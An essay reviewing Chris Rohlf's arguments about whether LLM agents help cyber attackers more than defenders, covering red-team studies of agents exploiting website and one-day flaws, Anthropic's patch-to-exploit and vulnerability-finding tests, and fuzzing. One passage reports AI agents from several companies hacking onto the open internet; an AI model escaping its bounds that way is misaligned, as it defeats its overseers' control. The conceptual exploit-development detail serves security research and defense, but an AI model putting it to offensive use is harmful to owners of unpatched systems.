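# Chris Rohlf on AI-enabled hacking and the balance between cyber attackers and defenders

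## Chris Rohlf's career, the terms of the debate and his first forecasts

Chris Rohlf is a security engineer and a non-resident research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization. He writes about how large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, affect computer security, and he disputes the view that they mainly make hacking easier. In 2024 he criticized two studies of AI hacking in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* and *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Later that year, in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, he argued that LLMs offer "significantly more uplift for defenders than attackers", though he did not consider that outcome certain. Uplift here means what a tool adds to what its user could already do with other tools.

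### Career

Rohlf came to AI from software security, where he has worked since 2003. CSET, where he is a member of the CyberAI Project, lists vulnerability research, exploitation and software engineering among his past roles. According to Black Hat, a large security conference, by 2012 he had worked as a principal consultant at Matasano Security in New York and founded his own firm, Leaf Security Research. He writes on his personal site, Root Cause, that he joined Black Hat's content review board in 2012. In a biography for the events directory Eventible, he says he has spent nearly a decade on the board and has built and sold a company. He does not name the company, but it is probably Leaf.

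His published discoveries include flaws in Firefox, Internet Explorer, Chrome, Safari and Opera. Many are memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are common in C and C++ programs and let a program read or write memory it should not. *Isolation Alloc* (2020) describes a defense he built that year against such flaws, a memory allocator called IsoAlloc written in fewer than 1,500 lines of C. A memory allocator is the code that gives a running program pieces of memory and takes them back. According to the project's description on Docs.rs, IsoAlloc's main protection is keeping objects of different sizes or types apart in memory. The flaw remains, but a program that writes past the end of one object is less likely to overwrite something an attacker wants to change. Rohlf was still doing this kind of work in July 2025, when, according to his home page, he audited networking code in GGML, a software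 library for running AI models, wrote a tool to test it and fixed some of the flaws he found.

Rohlf's employer also had a stake in the question he writes about. On June 27, 2025, The AI Policy Podcast released an episode with Rohlf and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. CSIS, the think tank that produces the podcast, described Rohlf as a security engineer at Meta. His own site identifies his employer only as "a big tech company", and it is unclear whether he still works at Meta in late 2026. Meta has released open-weight models, notably in its Llama series, which means anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Nobody can recall such a model once it is out, so rules that treat AI as a hacking danger could weigh heavily on companies that release them. Meta's stake is a reason to check Rohlf's arguments, most of which are technical enough to be checked.

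### The life of one flaw

One old example illustrates most of the terms used in this debate. ImageMagick is free software that many websites use to process uploaded pictures. In 2016 researchers showed that an attacker could upload a malformed image and make the web server run commands the attacker chose. The error in ImageMagick was a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. The malformed image was an exploit, code or input that uses a vulnerability to make a program do what its owner forbids.

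Until ImageMagick's developers learned of the error, it was a zero-day vulnerability, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. After its discovery, it received an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. Each entry, called a CVE, has an identifier (here CVE-2016-3714) and a short description. Researchers often also publish a proof of concept, which demonstrates that someone can exploit the flaw. The developers release a corrected version, or patch.

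But a patch protects only the machines it is installed on. A vulnerability that is public but not yet fixed on every system is called a one-day vulnerability, and this one remained on some prominent systems. In October 2016, Facebook paid a $40,000 reward after learning that the flaw affected its systems, as Security Affairs recounts in *Yahoobleed*.

One-days are easier to attack than zero-days, since the attacker can start from the published description and compare the software before and after the patch. Defenders also have less time to patch them. The average time from a CVE's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the intelligence firm VulnCheck that CyberScoop reported in July 2026. Defenders have more to patch as well, since the US National Vulnerability Database had recorded over 45,000 vulnerabilities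 for 2026 by late July, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Business Report's *AI is uncovering software security flaws at a record pace*, which draws on Bloomberg, attributes the rise largely to AI.

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools such as a browser or a terminal, which it uses over many steps. Given the CVE description of the ImageMagick flaw, an agent might write a malformed image, upload it, read the server's response, change the image and try again. Facebook's security team could run the same agent to find the unpatched server before a criminal did. This makes the agent dual use, meaning usable for both protection and attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) says the dual-use nature of AI is "nowhere more evident than in cyber". Rohlf agrees that AI is dual use in this field, but he disagrees with many others about which use will matter more.

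Part of that disagreement is about the defender's dilemma, the idea that a defender must protect every weak point while an attacker needs only one. Facebook, for example, had to find every server with the old ImageMagick on it, while an attacker had to find just one. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026), Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated other software that depends on it. Ellis expects AI to widen the gap, since an attacker can automate exploits against tens of thousands of targets while defenders wait for budgets and approvals. Rohlf starts from the same dilemma but reasons that, because defense is more expensive than offense, a tool that makes skilled work cheaper helps the defender more.

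The debate is about the offense-defense balance, the relative cost and difficulty of attacking and of defending computer systems. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, gathered arguments for an advantage on either side in various aspects of cyber operations, then considered how AI at different levels of advancement might change them. In his framing, an answer for one aspect need not hold for another, so it is probably a mistake to treat the balance as a single measure.

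By September 2026 a blunter version of the argument had reached the general public, after AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies had hacked their way onto the open internet. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) interviewed security professionals who took the incidents seriously but rejected the predictions of doom that followed. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne said it was "magical thinking" to go from AI that can hack everything to AI that controls everything. Rohlf had complained of "alarmist narratives" about AI and security two years earlier, when the agents were far weaker.

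### The 2021 forecasts and the 2023 review

Rohlf made his first forecasts in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, in *AI Code Generation and Cybersecurity*. He wrote the article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, in response to Copilot, a new tool from the code-hosting company GitHub that completed short pieces of code as a programmer typed. In September 2023 he reviewed the article passage by passage in *AI Code Generation and Cyber Security Retrospective* and tested some of its claims on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

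In 2021 no widely available system could write programs with complex logic, and Rohlf called larger programs "a likely next step". Two years later he described a program to GPT-4 in ordinary language and judged the resulting code impressive, though not of production quality. He also found that the model sped up his routine work in C and C++. He explained its limits by saying that an LLM predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and does not analyze what the code means. He thought better instructions, such as details of the machine the program would run on, could make up for much of this.

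Rohlf's forecast about software testing was the closest to his own trade. In 2021 he argued that programmers leave much of their code without automated tests because writing them takes time and expertise. He said an AI system could produce tests for every function it wrote at almost no cost, and engineers would catch defects long before the code reached users, though people might still have to fix them. In 2023 he explained that he had meant unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, and fuzzers, which look for flaws by feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Fuzzing works well on C code, but somebody first has to write a harness, a small program that passes the generated inputs to the function under test.

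Rohlf asked GPT-4 for a fuzzer for a widely reused function that parses web requests, and within seconds he had "most of a working fuzzer". He had picked the function partly because it was probably in the model's training data, so this was an easier test than obscure code inside a company would be. He thought a system that could look up individual functions might extend the method to any function. A later result supports this forecast. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that in summer 2024, in a challenge run by the US defense research agency DARPA, an LLM-based agent autonomously found and patched a vulnerability in the database SQLite.

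Rohlf also expected AI to reduce duplicated code. Programmers often write their own version of something a well-tested library already provides, and each private version adds to the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can try to reach. An AI tool could recognize the duplicate and suggest the library instead. He noted that a tool that recommended outdated libraries would introduce their known vulnerabilities. AI could also rewrite old code to work with a newer version of a library, a chore that engineers put off, and so shorten the time a one-day vulnerability stays open.

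His 2023 trial of this idea is the weakest of the three. He gave GPT-4 a short C function that reverses a string, and was pleased when it suggested an existing function as a replacement, which he said was in the standard C library. Standard C has no function for reversing a string, although C++ does. The episode shows how easily even an expert can accept a plausible suggestion about code without checking it.

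In the 2021 article, Rohlf also warned that AI-generated code would be only as secure as the code in the training data, and that it could create vulnerabilities faster than people could find them. Attackers might plant malicious examples in the training data. He worried in particular about the "bugdoor", a subtle vulnerability that someone inserts on purpose and can later pass off as a mistake. Models obscure the origin of the code they generate, which makes a suspicious line very hard to trace. He therefore urged government and industry to invest in the security of open-source software, which these models are trained on.

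In 2023 he was less worried about the quality of the code. He expected models to go on writing imperfect code, but thought the same models could write tests that expose the errors. This helps only if somebody runs the tests and acts on the results, and the amount of AI-written code has grown. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) reports that LLMs were writing a quarter of the new code at Google by the end of 2024. He had less to offer on the origin of code. He suggested that compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run, might label AI-written parts, but the label would not reveal which training examples lay behind them. He also added a danger missing from the 2021 article. If a system runs whatever code an LLM gives it, an attacker can hide instructions in material the model reads and so get their own code onto the machine.

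The forecast most relevant to the later dispute dates from 2021, when Rohlf expected AI to strengthen "traditionally less-sophisticated malicious actors" by cutting the time they need to build attack tools. In 2023 he concluded that this "nightmare scenario" had not happened. He wrote that AI did not yet let attackers scale up or improve their attacks in ways that added to their advantage, and that the best defenses do not depend on knowing which tool the attacker uses. IsoAlloc is a defense of this type, since it separates objects in memory whether a person or a machine wrote the exploit. He also observed that defending complex systems takes many skilled people, while attacking them does not. This seems to imply that unskilled attackers were already doing well enough without AI that it had little to offer them.

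He gave no evidence for this conclusion beyond his own judgment as a practitioner. All three GPT-4 trials involved writing or improving software. He did not ask the model to help a novice with an attack, and he cited no figures on incidents. His conclusion was probably right for 2023. He cautioned that his belief that AI held more promise for defenders "may not always be true" and that new developments deserved close watching.

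His own estimate of the models soon rose. In February 2025, Rohlf wrote on the social network Bluesky that he had given OpenAI's o3-mini-high a slightly modified version of crackaddr.c, a test program based on an old flaw in the mail software Sendmail. He called such reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, "a game changer" for code analysis. He limited the praise to "non-agentic" use, in which the model reads code and answers without using tools.

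Models can now do much more than that. The security company Forescout tested 50 of them, including commercial, open-source and underground ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that 93 percent failed at developing exploits in 2025, but half could produce a working exploit on their own in 2026. A novice in 2026 can therefore get help that Rohlf could reasonably think unavailable in 2023. Confirmed criminal use of AI for zero-day exploits, the most demanding kind of use, was still rare by the middle of 2026. In testimony for a US House hearing that June, Google (2026) described criminals who had used an AI model to help find a zero-day vulnerability and turn it into an exploit, which they planned to use on a mass scale. Google worked with the software's maker to patch the flaw before they could, and said this was the only confirmed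 case it had seen.

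## His case against two 2024 studies of AI hacking agents

Both studies that Rohlf criticized in 2024 came from Daniel Kang, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and his colleagues. The group published a study of agents that hack websites in February and another on one-day vulnerabilities in April. Rohlf replied on February 19 and April 21. He assumed good faith both times but thought the group had shown much less than it claimed.

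### The website study

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an LLM agent on 15 vulnerabilities in websites they ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack harms nobody. Most were well-known types, such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting. In SQL injection, the attacker types database commands into a form and the site's database runs them. In cross-site scripting, the attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers.

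The agent consisted of GPT-4 with a web browser, a terminal, six public documents about web hacking and detailed instructions. The researchers told it to hack the site but not which flaw to look for. It had five tries at each flaw and ten minutes per try. A flaw counted as exploited if any try succeeded, since a real attacker needs to succeed only once. GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws, or 73.3 percent, though only 42.7 percent of its individual tries succeeded. It failed on three of the five flaws that the researchers rated hard. GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw, and eight open-weight models exploited none. Without the documents and the detailed instructions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 13 percent.

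Rohlf's main objection was that the study had no baseline. A website that receives a malformed request usually returns an error page and keeps running, so an attacker can keep guessing. Tools without AI have long taken advantage of this. Rohlf named sqlmap, which finds and exploits SQL injections, and Burp, a broader kit for testing websites. He wrote that when he last tested websites professionally, over 15 years earlier, he and his colleagues already automated the kind of "blind" SQL injection that the study presented as one of its complex tasks. If sqlmap could have broken into the same sites, GPT-4's success would be little evidence of new danger.

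The researchers did compare the agent's cost with a human's. They estimated $9.81 per website for the agent and about $80 for a security analyst who spends 20 minutes on each of five attempts. But anyone who could do the job with sqlmap wouldn't pay an analyst, so this comparison doesn't answer Rohlf's question. His own comparison was also loose. He said the agent made about as many "function calls" as the requests he would expect from traditional tools, or slightly fewer. But a function call is one use of a tool by the model, and a script that runs in a single call can send many requests.

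Rohlf could not run sqlmap on the same sites because the researchers had not released them. They also withheld their prompts and the six documents on ethical grounds, but offered details to other researchers on request. Rohlf found the secrecy strange because the attacks were not new. He overstated it when he wrote that they had chosen not to discuss "anything about their prompts", since the paper lists the best prompt's instructions, such as trying a new strategy after a failure. The missing sites are a bigger gap because the paper describes each flaw in only a sentence or so, which is not enough to tell how hard it was to find. In one account of a successful attack, GPT-4 read the source code. Rohlf took this to mean that the agent could see code that a private business would not normally share.

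The researchers also tried the agent on about 50 live websites, chosen partly because they looked old and possibly unmaintained. It found one cross-site scripting flaw. Rohlf wrote that this flaw "was not exploitable", but the researchers did not say that. They wrote that they found "no concrete harm" because the site recorded no personal information. A planted script might well have run in visitors' browsers but had nothing worth stealing. The researchers, for their part, overstated the result when they called their findings "the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models" in their conclusion. The sandboxed sites were their own, and the one live flaw had harmed nobody. One find in about 50 sites is probably a better guide to what GPT-4 could do to real websites in early 2024 than the 73 percent success rate on the sandboxed sites, though nobody knows how many of the live sites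 had a flaw to find.

### The one-day study

In April the group turned to flaws in real software. The Register reported that Kang and three colleagues had collected 15 one-day vulnerabilities in open-source programs, including website software, Python packages and software for managing containers, which are isolated compartments for running programs. A GPT-4 agent given the CVE description exploited 13 of them, or 87 percent. Without the description it exploited one, or 7 percent. Nine other models and two open-source security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none. The two tools gave the group a baseline this time, although it did not include sqlmap or Burp.

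Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those, so it could not have relied on its training data alone for them. Rohlf argued that it could have looked up how to exploit them. The group's diagram of the agent included web search results, and The Register had learned that the agent could follow links in CVE descriptions. Rohlf searched for public exploits and found them for 11 of the 15 flaws (not necessarily the same 11). Most were a few lines long, and the official database entry for each flaw linked to them. He concluded that GPT-4 had worked as "an intelligent scanner and crawler" that joined up existing pieces of code.

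The drop from 87 to 7 percent is consistent with the model either reasoning its way to an exploit or searching for a ready-made one, because it would need the description of the flaw in both cases.

Rohlf tried to tell the two explanations apart using CVE-2024-21626, the flaw in the container software. He gave GPT-4 only the CVE description, and it failed. The attack depends on a small technical detail that the description omits and the public demonstrations include. The test shows that the description alone was not enough for GPT-4, at least when Rohlf asked, but not that the group's agent copied the answer. Rohlf does not say how many times he tried, or whether GPT-4 had a running copy of the software to test on, as the agent did. An agent with a running copy might find a missing detail by trial and error.

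By Rohlf's own count, copying from public exploits cannot explain every success either. The agent exploited 13 flaws and he found public exploits for 11, so at least two successes had no public exploit to copy. Those two flaws may have been simple enough to work out from the description.

He was also surprisingly optimistic about the agent's two failures. In one case, the researchers suggested that a description written in Chinese had confused the agent. Rohlf gave GPT-4 the Chinese text and got a detailed explanation of the flaw and of the code that demonstrated it. In the other, the agent could not navigate a web application's interface, and Rohlf suspected that better browser software would easily solve this. Both remarks suggest that a better-built agent would have scored higher, which seems at odds with his title's claim that agents "can not" exploit such flaws.

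### Rohlf's test for hacking claims

Rohlf never set out his test as a list, but the same demands run through both posts. As a procedure for checking a report that an AI system can hack, they come to this:

1. Run existing tools on the same targets and see whether the AI system does better, or does as well for less money.
2. Remove access to published answers. Use flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, give the model only the description, and cut it off from the web.
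3. Release the prompts, the code and the model's outputs, so that other people can repeat the test and see where each exploit came from.
4. Ask whether the result needed AI at all. Rohlf tells his colleagues not to confuse "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI".

The easiest way to improve the one-day study would have been to cut off the agent's web access. Even without a new experiment, the agent's logs might have settled the argument by showing, for each flaw, whether it opened a page with a public exploit and pasted in the code, as Rohlf thought, or worked from the description and corrected its own errors. The group released no logs, so Rohlf had to infer copying from the agent's design and from how easy the exploits were to find. His inference was reasonable, and probably correct for the simplest flaws.

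The last step is harder to apply. Kang agreed with part of it before Rohlf's second post appeared, telling Dark Reading, for *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories*, that the agent "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do". But if an AI result is unimportant whenever a skilled person could do the same thing, almost no hacking result could ever matter. The more useful measure is uplift, or how much the agent adds to what its user can already do. An agent that only fetches and runs a public exploit gives little uplift to someone who can already do that, but it could give more to someone who can't, or who wants to do it to thousands of machines. Rohlf accepted that LLMs are good at scaling up this sort of tedious work, but he did not count that as a new capability or think it changed the balance between attackers and defenders.

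In his titles, Rohlf says that agents "cannot" hack websites or exploit one-day vulnerabilities, but in the posts he shows only that Fang and colleagues had not proved they can. He also understood "autonomously" differently. Fang and colleagues used it for an agent that works without human feedback, which includes one that searches the web, finds an exploit and runs it on its target, however little it invents. Rohlf took the word to imply that the agent finds the flaw and writes the exploit itself. Much of his second post is therefore about whether the agent's work was original, and he could be entirely right about that even if the post's title is false.

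Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, shared Rohlf's doubts about the one-day paper. When The Stack showed him the paper, he said it "shows no real evidence". The Stack also wrote to the lead author but got no reply.

The researchers do not seem to have answered Rohlf directly. On May 2, eleven days after his second post, their university published an interview with Kang by Adams (2024), *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*. Kang said the group had been the first to show what LLM agents could do in cybersecurity, and that he had spoken to policymakers and congressional staff. Adams does not mention the criticism. In June, Kang came closer to addressing the question of baselines in IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024). He said AI developers were wrong to describe their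 models as no better than automatic scanning tools at finding vulnerabilities. He argued that the developers had tested chatbots, which cannot reach the websites they are supposed to attack.

### The zero-day agent teams

Kang was talking about the group's next paper, which dealt with some of Rohlf's objections without naming him. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) withheld the CVE description and replaced the single agent with a team. The flaws were already public, so they were zero-day vulnerabilities only in the sense that the agents were not given descriptions of them. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) published the final version under the same title.

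A single agent that starts on one type of attack has trouble switching to another. In the team, a planning agent explores the website and decides where to attack, and a manager then picks specialists, each of which knows one type of attack, such as SQL injection. With GPT-4 as the model, the team exploited 42 percent of 14 flaws within five tries, and 18 percent of its individual tries succeeded. Its success rate on individual tries was 4.3 times that of the group's earlier agent without the flaw's description, and its rate over five tries was twice as high. An agent that had the description still did 1.8 times as well as the team. The 2024 version reported higher success rates, 53 percent within five tries and 33 percent on individual tries, for a slightly different set of flaws.

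The study goes a long way toward meeting the objection about published answers. All 14 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and Zhu and colleagues checked that the agents did not search for them. In one run an agent exploited a cross-site scripting flaw other than the one in the CVE, so it was not following that entry's public exploit. (It had logged in with credentials from the researchers.)

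One failure supports Rohlf, however. Both the one-day study and the team study included CVE-2024-25635, a flaw in the ticketing system alf.io. Rohlf had noted that the exploit seemed to be little more than a request to the right web address. The agent with the CVE description succeeded, but the team without it failed because it never found the address, which did not appear anywhere on the site. Finding the address was therefore most of the difficulty, at least for this flaw.

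The other objections still apply. ZAP and Metasploit again exploited nothing, but the group never ran sqlmap by itself. It left sqlmap out of the 2024 version because the tool's slow timing tests did not fit within a ten-minute limit. In the 2026 version, it gave sqlmap to the SQL injection specialist as a tool. That is a sensible way to build an agent, but it does not show how many of the three SQL injection flaws sqlmap could have exploited alone. The group also withheld its code and prompts again, at OpenAI's request. This matters because the researchers chose background documents for "the specific vulnerability at hand" and adapted the prompts to each flaw. They probably meant documents about each type of flaw, which would be harmless, but an outsider cannot check.

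### Anthropic's 2026 study of exploits built from patches

Anthropic's researchers later ran a test much closer to the one Rohlf had asked for. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) examined whether models could turn a security patch into a working exploit. ("N-day" is their term for a one-day vulnerability.) Working back from a patch to the flaw used to be slow work for specialists. The researchers cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 one-day vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

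The first experiment used 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Each model worked on a machine with a terminal and a text editor but no internet access. The model received the code changes, the name of the component, a severity rating, and copies of the software from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld the public advisory and removed the developers' test for the bug, which might have given the answer away. These conditions were stricter than those Rohlf had proposed, which would have let the model read the CVE description.

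The model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which showed that it had hit the right bug. Then it had to build an exploit that read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code should not be able to reach, again only on the old version. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws and working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and two other models built one each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, typically publishes a fix in its source code 19 days before users receive it, so an attacker with such a model could have a working exploit while users are still vulnerable.

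The second experiment used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, all of which became public after the models' training data ended. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program and an automatic reconstruction of its code. They also received Microsoft's short public advisory, but again had no network access. Each model started as a user with few privileges and had to gain full control of the machine. Mythos Preview succeeded on eight of the 21, at an average cost of about $2,000 in model use. No other model succeeded on any. To grade an exploit, the researchers rebuilt it from its source code and ran it on a fresh machine, where an AI grader also checked for cheating.

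Rohlf's objection about copying does not apply to these results, since a model without internet access cannot download a public exploit. His remark in April 2024 that there was "still little evidence" that LLMs could discover or exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities is also out of date. Taking over Windows from a low-privilege account is far harder than the few-line exploits he had found online. However, the models started from a patch that showed them where to look, so they did not discover these flaws themselves.

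The models were not compared directly with existing tools, though it is not clear which tool would be the right comparison. The Windows models already had the output of standard software for comparing two versions of a program, and turning that output into an exploit was the part that used to need an expert. The results therefore suggest real uplift, at least in speed and cost. Xiao and colleagues go further, writing that a lone operator could now do this "with no specialized expertise". They did not test that claim, since security researchers built the setup and no novice took part. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript component on its own, not the whole browser, and a real attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

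The researchers published the design, the success counts and the costs, but not the exploits or the models' transcripts, so outsiders still cannot tell how a particular exploit came about. Rohlf's argument for full release is weaker here than in 2024, when he said that publishing would put nobody at risk because the attacks were old and exploits for most of the flaws were already public. New exploits for recent Windows flaws, by contrast, could do real damage on unpatched machines.

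## What AI changes in finding, fixing and exploiting software flaws

In *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, an August 2025 article for CSET, Rohlf described what language models can do to find, fix and exploit software flaws. He thought AI was beginning to automate finding and fixing them, but he was more cautious about exploitation. Within a year or so, models had passed several of the limits he described, though largely in the way he expected.

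### Finding flaws

Critics often say that LLMs mostly repeat patterns from their training data. Rohlf argued that this can be a strength in security, because most flaws that researchers find each year are variants of known types, and entirely new types are rare. Finding variants requires matching patterns across a huge amount of code, which suits a language model.

He did not think pattern matching was enough. In early experiments, researchers asked models to spot flaws just by reading code, and the models made things up and lost track of how complex programs run. Rohlf preferred an agent that operates the tools security engineers already use. For a software library, his example runs as follows:

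1. The agent analyzes the library and writes fuzzing harnesses for the functions that other programs call.
2. It builds a set of starting inputs, so that the fuzzer reaches more of the code early on.
3. It runs the fuzzer and interprets the results.
4. It proposes fixes, and uses what the run turned up to plan the next one.

Rohlf's own practice was less automated. In *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*, published about a week before the article, Rohlf (2025) described auditing the GGML server that lets one computer hand calculations to others. He noticed that the project's public fuzzers did not cover it. Network servers can be awkward to fuzz, so he created two connected endpoints inside one program, wrote the fuzzer's data into one and gave the other to the server. The fuzzer could then track which code each input reached and adjust the next input. It crashed the server almost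 at once, using commands in the wrong order and messages with enormous declared sizes.

Rohlf also found, by reading the code, that the server was sending its clients raw memory addresses. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) protects a program by putting its contents at unpredictable addresses, so a leaked address helps an attacker who has a second flaw to use. One published attack on this server combines a leaked address with a second flaw to run commands on the machine. Rohlf replaced some of the addresses with random identifiers and noted that many leaks remained.

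OpenAI's o4-mini helped him with most of this research. He said it sped up the analysis significantly but "missed even obvious security issues", and it did not recognize the address leaks when he tried it on them. These results fell far short of the "game changer" Rohlf had seen in a similar model in February. The program in that test was well known and probably in the model's training data. GGML's server was less familiar, and a person still had to choose the target, work out how to fuzz it and catch the leaks.

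Six months later, an AI system was finding flaws in OpenSSL, much more heavily examined software that encrypts a large part of the internet's traffic. On January 27, 2026, OpenSSL's developers announced 12 new vulnerabilities, all found by the security company AISLE using AI. A human researcher independently reported one of them 33 days after AISLE did. Ten were of low severity, one moderate and one high. Three had been in the code since 1998–2000. The count doesn't depend on AISLE's own claims, because OpenSSL's developers are strict about what they accept as a vulnerability. Most of the flaws that AISLE described were of familiar types, such as writing past the end of a buffer, which fits Rohlf's argument about variants.

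AI has also made false reports easier to produce. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their reward program in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written submissions, even though AISLE had reported real flaws to them.

Anthropic's models then showed how much of the work an agent could do without a fuzzer. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe their tests of it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability.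 The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. Each copy of the model focused on a different file to spread the search, and another copy checked the reports and threw out the trivial ones.

Rohlf had written that AI agents were "limited by the capabilities of the traditional tools they are driving". A flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, is good evidence that this no longer holds. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 means "no slice". If a file contains enough slices, a real one gets this number, and FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes outside its memory. Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer is very unlikely to produce 65,536 by chance. Fuzzers and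 human reviewers had missed the flaw for 16 years. The flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

Rohlf also doubted that an AI-driven fuzzer could find flaws in business logic, where the code runs without error but allows something it should forbid. These flaws cause no crash for a fuzzer to detect. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview found many logic flaws, including a way around certificate checks in a cryptography library. The evidence for this is thinner, since most of the flaws were still unpatched and the researchers withheld the details. Rohlf was also thinking of flaws that appear only when an application interacts with other systems, but Anthropic's basic setup examined one project at a time.

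The same caution applies to Anthropic's overall count of thousands of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. That is a good record, but the other reports had not had the same review.

### What the halting problem rules out

Rohlf traced the difficulty of finding flaws to two results in theoretical computer science. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, and no single method can do this correctly for every program. Rice's theorem extends this limit to any property of programs' behavior that some programs have and others don't, such as whether a program can ever write outside its memory.

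No flaw detector can be perfect, because a perfect one could tell us whether any program stops, which is impossible. For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P in a safe enclosure and then writes outside its own memory. The new program misbehaves only if P stops, so a perfect detector that checked it would also tell us whether P stops.

Rohlf wrote that these limits "persist even when applying AI". He was right, but we can infer very little from this about how many flaws a model can find. The theorems rule out a method that is correct for every possible program. A method can still be right about most of the programs people write, and it can prove a particular program safe. The same limits apply to human experts, who regularly find flaws.

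Showing that a flaw exists is also much easier than showing that none does. One input that triggers the flaw is enough, and anyone can run the program to check it. Showing that a program has no flaws means accounting for every input, and no general method can do this. Undecidability is therefore a bigger problem for someone who has to guarantee that software is safe than for someone looking for a flaw to exploit.

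Rohlf also mentioned cost, which is a more practical limit. By April 2026 it was low enough for very thorough searches. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely.

### Ptacek's view that agents need few tools

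Thomas Ptacek, who was paid for 15 years to find and exploit vulnerabilities, shares Rohlf's view that the work is mostly pattern matching. He draws a much stronger conclusion from it in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a blog post from March 30, 2026, where he expects agents to take over most human vulnerability research. He argues that models have absorbed a vast amount of source code and all the documented types of flaw, and that an agent "never gets bored" and can test its own attempts, since an exploit either works or doesn't.

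Ptacek at first imagined agents equipped with fuzzers and other specialized tools, much as Rohlf had. He changed his mind after talking to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. Carlini used a short script that gave Claude the same request for every source file in a project, then had Claude check each report. According to Ptacek, almost all the reports that came through this process were correct. If so, Rohlf's fuzzing loop is more elaborate than it needs to be, at least for finding flaws in source code.

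Ptacek also thinks a shortage of experts has protected a lot of bad software. The best exploit developers worked on browsers and phones, which paid well, and left routers, printers and databases alone. Agents can attack all of them. I think this is the most important point missing from Rohlf's article, which covers how well models do the work but not which targets become worth the effort.

Ptacek predicted that exploit development would change drastically "within the next few months", and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight days later. He had been talking to one of the people who tested it, which makes the timing a bit less impressive.

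Some of Ptacek's colleagues doubted that the change would be so easy. One thought that layers of defense would keep flaws difficult to exploit even after they became easy to find, and that agents would still depend on good tools. Another pointed out that many advanced techniques have never been written down, so models may not be able to reproduce them.

### Fixing flaws

Rohlf's advice on fixing flaws has held up better than what he said about the limits on finding them. A good fix removes the root cause of a flaw, covers every route by which an attacker could reach it, and doesn't slow down or break the rest of the program. He warned against fixes that merely "patch the exploit". Suppose a program trusts the length stated in a picture file and copies that many bytes into a space that is too small. Rejecting large files might stop the known exploit, but a small file with a false length would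 still get through, so the program has to check the stated length against the size of the space.

A real example comes from llama.cpp, a project that includes the GGML server. A calculation in its code for loading model files overflowed, so the program reserved too little memory. The developers fixed the flaw, but according to Intruder, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, the fix "overlooked some areas", and an attacker could still write at least 528 bytes past the end of the reserved memory. The developers had to patch the same file again.

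Rohlf suggested testing a fix by having a model attack the repaired program. If the attack works, the fix is bad, but if it fails, the fix may be good or the model may have missed something. He saw a risk in relying on this test too much, because a model might produce a fix that stops its own exploit and little else. He thought people might still have to check the result.

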